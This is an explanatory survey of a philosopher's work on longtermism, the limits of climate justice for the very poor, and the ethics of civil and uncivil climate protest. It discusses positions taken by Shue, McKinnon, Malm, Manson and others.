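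A charter city need not have low taxes or weak unions, and a socialist city would be an experiment too. The libertarianism is easier to see in the arrangement as a whole. It resembles the utopia of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in which people may found any kind of community they like and leave when they want. If a city taxes its rich residents to pay for hospitals, they can move to one that doesn't. To prevent this, some larger government would have to tax all the cities, which would limit the experiment. MacAskill could accept such a limit, so the claim that experimentalism implies libertarianism seems too strong. But MacAskill would need to explain who sets the limits, and Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) had already criticized MacAskill for showing little interest in institutions or the role of violence in them.

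McLaughlin adds that longtermists often don't seem to realise how much they disagree with one another. Ord hopes that humanity will work out together what to aim for, while MacAskill wants many societies to try different things. The two ideas are partly compatible, since the results of those experiments could help humanity decide what to aim for, but they call for quite different institutions.

### A dispute about having children

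Most published replies are about longtermism and politics in general, but the philosopher Richard Chappell responded directly to one sentence in McLaughlin's paper. That sentence concerns the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that adding a happy person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. Longtermists generally reject this idea, and McLaughlin remarks that rejecting it seems to entail a moralism about procreation that conflicts with basic feminist commitments.

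In *The No Duty No Good Fallacy*, Chappell takes McLaughlin to be reasoning that if happy lives were good, people would have a duty to create them. Chappell considers this a bad inference, because saving a dialysis patient is good even though nobody has to donate a kidney. McLaughlin replied online that the sentence was an aside and wasn't about duties. To moralise, in McLaughlin's sense, is to judge a decision morally when such judgement is out of place. McLaughlin conceded that the word "basic" might be too strong, but pointed to the role that moralised views of procreation have played in subordinating women. McLaughlin also argued that because longtermism is supposed to guide collective priorities, longtermists should want people to think of having children as morally good. Chappell agreed, and saw nothing wrong with this as long as the decision stays entirely with the individual.

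Chappell is right that the value of happy lives doesn't settle what anyone may demand of women. A longtermist government that wanted more children could pay for childcare, which many feminists support, or restrict abortion, which they would oppose. McLaughlin worries about which of these a government would choose, and pointing out a fallacy can't answer that.

### Longtermism and democracy

McLaughlin also says that longtermists are uninterested in political thought. This is too sweeping if it includes Schmidt and Barrett (2023). In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, they compare longtermism with values such as justice and democracy and find the conflicts less clear-cut than they first appear. They defend institutional longtermism, the view that we should give significant weight to very long-term effects when we evaluate institutions. Schmidt argues similarly in *The Freedom of Future People*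 that protecting future people's freedom can justify some restrictions now, for instance to limit climate change, but that near-term and long-term freedom largely go together.

Whether institutional longtermism is compatible with democracy depends partly on what "significant" means. A parliament required to consider a report on each law's long-term effects can still ignore the report. Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutional longtermism requires much more, such as expert panels that can veto elected officials or rules that only a 90% majority can repeal, and conclude that it isn't compatible with democracy. Democracies already protect some things, including basic rights, from simple majorities, so entrenchment alone can't be the objection. But the minorities protected today can vote and complain, whereas people thousands of years away can't correct experts who use a veto on their behalf.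 Schmidt and Barrett can avoid this objection by settling for weaker institutions, but voters could then abolish those institutions.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think governments don't need longtermism to justify spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They grant that a prominent longtermist argument goes too far, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation to reduce existential risk. They think democratic governments can't base policy on that argument. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for things like road safety, also supports this spending.

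Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government programme could reduce by 1 in 10,000 the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. On average, this would save 10,000 people alive today. If the government normally spends up to $5 million to save a life, the programme is worth up to $50 billion, even without counting anybody in the far future.

This is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks that only longtermists have reason to make catastrophic risk a priority, but it doesn't settle who should pay. A poorer country of the same size might be able to spend only $500,000 to save a life, so the same protection would be worth only $5 billion by its own calculation, although just as many people would be in danger. If the programme cost $20 billion, the rich country should buy it and the poor country should not, unless the rich country owes the poor one help.

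## What follows when those who owe the most do not act?

On nearly every account of climate justice, rich countries owe it to poor ones to cut their own emissions and pay for clean energy, but they mostly have not done so. McLaughlin has worked on what this noncompliance means for very poor people, who still need energy, and for people who want to make their governments act.

### The limit

Suppose 10 units of emissions remain in the carbon budget. Poor people need 8 units for subsistence, including electricity, clean water and cooking fuel, and nobody is offering them clean energy. The rich could get by on the other 2 but will use 6. If the poor use all 8, the world emits 14 units and exceeds the budget by 4. If they use only the 4 units the rich leave them, they get half of what they need.

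Almost all theorists of climate justice accept what McLaughlin calls the limit, the principle that very badly off people should not bear the costs of mitigation. Philosophers used to treat it as obvious because the rich could easily cover the poor's share. In the thesis, McLaughlin cites an estimate that mitigation would cost roughly 2% of the world's output, about a year's economic growth. But now that so little of the carbon budget remains, sparing the poor can add to warming. *The limit of climate justice* grew out of a thesis chapter with the same title, in which McLaughlin tries to state the limit so that it still makes sense in this situation.

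### Shue's version

The best-known version comes from Henry Shue, who distinguishes subsistence emissions, such as those from water treatment, from luxury emissions, such as those from raising expensive beef for restaurants. Shue argued that people in desperate poverty should not have to limit their emissions, and so stay poor, so that others can keep their luxuries. McLaughlin calls this "the permission" and has several objections to it.

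Shue's principle protects access to a single good, but poor people can lose out in other ways. If climate change drives people across a border, a poor neighbouring country may have to build housing for them, and a right to emit would not relieve it of that cost. Shue has since accepted a similar criticism, and agrees that what matters is people's basic interests, not the emissions they use to meet them.

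McLaughlin also thinks the phrase "in order that" becomes a problem as the budget shrinks. In the example, if the poor made do with 4 units, the rich could use their 6 without exceeding the budget, which is the unfairness Shue describes. But if the budget were empty, the rich would have to give up all their luxury emissions anyway, so the poor would not be going without for their sake. McLaughlin applies this argument earlier, as soon as rich countries' emissions no longer fit in the budget whatever the poor do. This seems too early. If the rich wanted 12 units with 10 left, they would have to give up 2 in any case, but they could keep 10 if the poor used none and only 2 if the poor used 8.

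Noncompliance causes a bigger problem. If the rich cut back to 2 units, there is room for the poor's 8, and Shue's principle gives the poor a right to them. If the rich use 6, they act wrongly, but McLaughlin argues that the principle doesn't settle whether the poor may still use 8 and push the world over the budget. One could read the principle as allowing subsistence emissions whenever the rich can cut back, whether or not they do. Then it would place no limit on the harm, since the poor could keep emitting for as long as the rich refused to change. McLaughlin doesn't blame Shue for this, because Shue drew the distinction before people thought in terms of a carbon budget, but does object to philosophers who still rely on the distinction, such as Stephen Gardiner.

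### The exemption

McLaughlin would replace the permission with the exemption, under which an agent whose capacity is below some threshold should bear none of the costs of climate change or climate policy. Capacity is roughly what an agent can afford. McLaughlin leaves the threshold open. Darrel Moellendorf sets it at poverty, and others might set it at what a person needs for a decent life. Ideally the exemption would protect individuals, but most climate policy applies to states, and exempting a state would also exempt its millionaires.

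The exemption doesn't give anyone a right to emissions as such. If the rich gave the poor clean energy, they could ask the poor to stop burning coal, because stopping would be no burden. If the rich give them nothing, making the poor stop would impose a severe burden on them, so the poor may use all 8 units. The exemption also covers the poor country that has to house migrants, and poor farmers whose crops fail because of warming. One reason for the exemption is that other people could bear these burdens much more easily, so it keeps what is attractive in Shue's view.

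McKinnon, the thesis's other supervisor, reaches a different result in *Climate Justice in a Carbon Budget* by treating emissions as a scarce good. McKinnon argues that however people first share out rights to emit, those rights will give way once the budget is nearly gone. Borrowing a phrase from Shue, McKinnon calls subsistence emissions an "avoidable necessity" because poor people need energy, but it doesn't have to come from carbon. Supplying them with other energy is therefore urgent. McLaughlin agrees, and the two views differ only if nobody supplies it. A right to a share of the budget would then run out with the budget, but the exemption would still hold, because it protects people from burdens and going without electricity is just as great a burden when the budget is empty.

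### The people harmed by the extra emissions

In the example, the 4 extra units will hurt somebody. McKinnon thinks that those who exceed their allocations are liable, other things being equal, to compensate innocent people who suffer as a result, and that people alive now should provide resources for future claims. The rich would be liable here because they used 4 units more than there was room for. In the thesis, McLaughlin argues that defaulting states may also owe more than their ability to pay would imply. Their noncompliance is a further wrong because it expresses disrespect for people alive now who are connected to the likely victims.

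However, compensation can't help someone who has drowned, and the rich may refuse to pay it as well. So it matters whether the exemption allows too much harm. Gardiner's objection that Moellendorf's target is too narrow would also apply to the exemption. McLaughlin replies that the exemption is only a minimum. A stricter Just Target can also protect nonhuman nature, and the poor take priority if the world can't protect everything.

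McLaughlin accepts that the exemption gives the wrong answer in one imagined case, where only two policies are available. One prevents most of the warming but places a small burden on some very poor people, while the other places no burden on the poor but lets the world warm substantially. The exemption rules out the first policy, yet most people would choose it if the total harm were great enough.

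McLaughlin keeps the exemption anyway, for two reasons. Climate change hurts poor people most, so a policy that allowed substantial warming would almost certainly burden them and violate the exemption too. The imagined case also excludes a policy in which the rich pay, though they could do so and stay rich. McLaughlin thinks it would be inappropriate to weaken the protection of the poor to fit such a case.

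Both points are plausible, but they don't help much when the rich refuse. A minister in a poor country deciding whether to approve a coal plant can't make rich countries pay for a solar one. If the minister blocks the plant, poor people go without electricity. If the minister approves it, the extra warming harms other poor people, whom the exemption also covers. Moellendorf would choose whatever sets back the poor least. In the thesis, McLaughlin takes no view on this "very tragic case", but says that the exemption needs a further principle to deal with it. A note to the published article suggests considering how far below the threshold each group is, and the net loss or gain. These could conflict if, for example, a plant gave 10 million poor people electricity but its emissions left a few thousand even poorer people without food.

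### Civil and uncivil disobedience

People in countries that fail to meet their responsibilities can try to make their governments act. In the 2024 paper on existential risk, McLaughlin suggests that the danger of catastrophe or extinction might help determine how far they may go. The philosopher John Rawls defines civil disobedience as public, peaceful and conscientious lawbreaking by people who accept the legal penalty. Uncivil disobedience lacks at least one of these features, as when protesters act secretly or damage property. The geographer Andreas Malm argues that a climate movement facing a threat this large should not restrict itself to civil disobedience, because a ruling order that destroys the foundations of life deserves no loyalty.

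McLaughlin points out that even Rawls might not require civility here. Rawls requires it in a "nearly just" state, where people have a duty both to obey the law and to oppose injustice. Breaking a law openly and accepting the penalty lets them oppose the injustice while showing respect for their fellow citizens. McLaughlin thinks states that contribute substantially to climate change are unlikely to meet the demanding standard of near justice.

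In *Climate activism has so far been fairly peaceful*, Jubb and McLaughlin give some reasons to doubt that citizens still owe one another civility when their country has fair courts and elections at home but harms people abroad. They borrow Candice Delmas's argument that if one reason to obey the law is that doing so helps prevent human misery, then preventing misery can also be a reason to disobey it. Likewise, if the law has authority because it helps people cooperate, it loses some of that authority when it fails to prevent climate change from destabilising the institutions people depend on. These arguments weaken the case for obedience, but protesters would still need to show that their actions prevent misery.

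Jubb and McLaughlin also object to treating uncivil climate protest as terrorism, which involves a threat of serious physical harm. British anti-radicalisation guidance had suggested that schools and universities refer students interested in Extinction Rebellion, along with those who admired Islamic State.

McLaughlin thinks serious injustice short of catastrophe could already justify some uncivil disobedience, as philosophers have argued about other injustices. The scale of the danger might still affect which uncivil acts are permissible, and in which circumstances. So far it may make little practical difference, because radical environmentalists, McLaughlin observes, overwhelmingly reject violence against people and focus on property, even though they often talk about war.

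McLaughlin also worries that appeals to extinction can seem to justify anything. Malm writes that property rights must be balanced against a weight that "must tend towards the infinite". If he means this literally, even a minuscule chance of reducing the danger would justify any amount of damage, and it's hard to see why it wouldn't justify harming people too. McLaughlin compares such appeals to the argument that we have no choice but to gamble on geoengineering, but notes that disrupting some property is far less drastic. McLaughlin also warns that opponents of climate policy often accuse protesters of exaggerating the danger.

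Militant protest might also put off the people a mass movement needs. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan suggest that peaceful mass movements are more likely to succeed than violent ones, partly because they can recruit supporters more easily. Moellendorf thinks mass mobilisation is the best answer to the power of money in politics. But Malm says successful peaceful movements have tended to coincide with more confrontational ones. Jubb and McLaughlin give the example of Martin Luther King, who suggested in his letter from a Birmingham jail that negotiating with him was necessary to avoid confrontation with more radical figures.

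This doesn't show that the radicals helped, since peaceful and militant protest may both be responses to the same injustice. In the 2024 paper, McLaughlin leaves open whether militancy would undermine a peaceful movement and whether a peaceful movement could succeed alone, and takes no view on how protesters ought to act.

### Protest as defence

Gardiner once suggested that the poor could justify subsistence emissions as self-defence, and McLaughlin was very sceptical. In *Not just war*, McLaughlin and Jubb reject a similar justification for violent climate protest. Malm had suggested that just war theory might help the climate movement, but McLaughlin and Jubb reply that reductivism, the dominant form of the theory, can't justify such protest. Reductivists hold that violence, even in war, can be justified only by individuals' rights to defend themselves and others. Christie explains in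 *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* that, on this kind of view, whether someone is liable to attack depends solely on their own moral responsibility.

This is easy to apply to a man with a knife. But suppose a million drivers together cause a flood that will kill ten people. Each driver's share of the harm is 1/100,000 of a death, far too little to justify injuring the driver. Injuring one driver would also save nobody, because the flood would still come. McLaughlin and Jubb likewise argue that, with climate change, reductivists will struggle to show that individuals are liable for enough harm to justify defensive force. They add that violent protest is unlikely to be necessary to protect anyone, since it won't effectively reduce individuals' vulnerability to climate change.

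In an earlier conference abstract, McLaughlin and Jubb explained why liability is a difficulty for the theory. The theory makes people liable only for harm they cause by themselves or as part of a structured collective, but emissions do harm because complex social and political practices combine them. They also argued that the theory permits too much in other cases, because it would implausibly make police officers who arrest climate protesters liable to serious and potentially lethal force.

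The argument about liability seems weaker for a large oil company than for a driver, because the company's managers form a structured collective. Christie also denies that people must be causally responsible for a harm to be liable to defensive force, so it might matter less that nobody can trace a particular death to a particular emitter. But violence would still have to protect somebody, and it might not, because other companies could sell more oil if one stopped.

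In *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, Manson (2024) defends a more limited claim. Manson argues that if people may destroy an attacker's weapon, they may sometimes damage property to protect others from climate change. Manson borrows the conditions from just war theory. The damage must protect something as important as basic human rights, have a reasonable chance of success, be proportionate and be a last resort. It must never target people. Manson adds that if no argument could support this line between people and property, sabotage would never be permissible.

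Such protest looks undemocratic, since a few people force their view on everyone else. Manson replies that nobody may reject basic human rights, even by majority vote. One could accept this and still doubt that a particular project violates anyone's rights. To show that the project's emissions are impermissible, Manson suggests either connecting them to actual harm or showing that they far exceed some population's fair share, but admits that both approaches are controversial. The second approach resembles the Fair Share View, but that view is about who should pay, and being owed money doesn't usually entitle people to damage the debtor's property.

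Manson avoids part of McLaughlin and Jubb's argument by permitting damage only to property, which takes less to justify than injuring a person. Their point that such acts protect nobody is harder to avoid. Manson answers that a single act needn't succeed alone if it is a necessary part of a promising strategy. But then the act's justification depends on what many people achieve together, and the act no longer looks much like defending someone from an attacker. The justification also depends partly on how the public reacts. Manson thinks activists should consider this but not give it too much weight, because many protesters people now admire were unpopular in their time.

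### People with nobody to confront

People who live a century from now will suffer from emissions they had no chance to protest against. In *Climate Resistance and the Far Future*, McLaughlin (2023) argues that the delay between emissions and their harm compounds the injustice. Even when people fail to stop an injustice, resisting it can let them assert themselves, act in solidarity and give testimony. McLaughlin calls these "resistance goods" and argues that they rely on forms of address, which people often achieve through political opposition. The delay threatens all three goods, so many future people will experience climate injustice as demeaning, isolating and silencing.

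Suppose a woman loses her home to the sea in 2150. She can't confront the ministers who ignored the warnings in 2020, but she could still protest with her neighbours against a government or company that has survived since then. Her ability to hold anyone to account therefore depends partly on whether such institutions last and accept responsibility for what they did before she was born.
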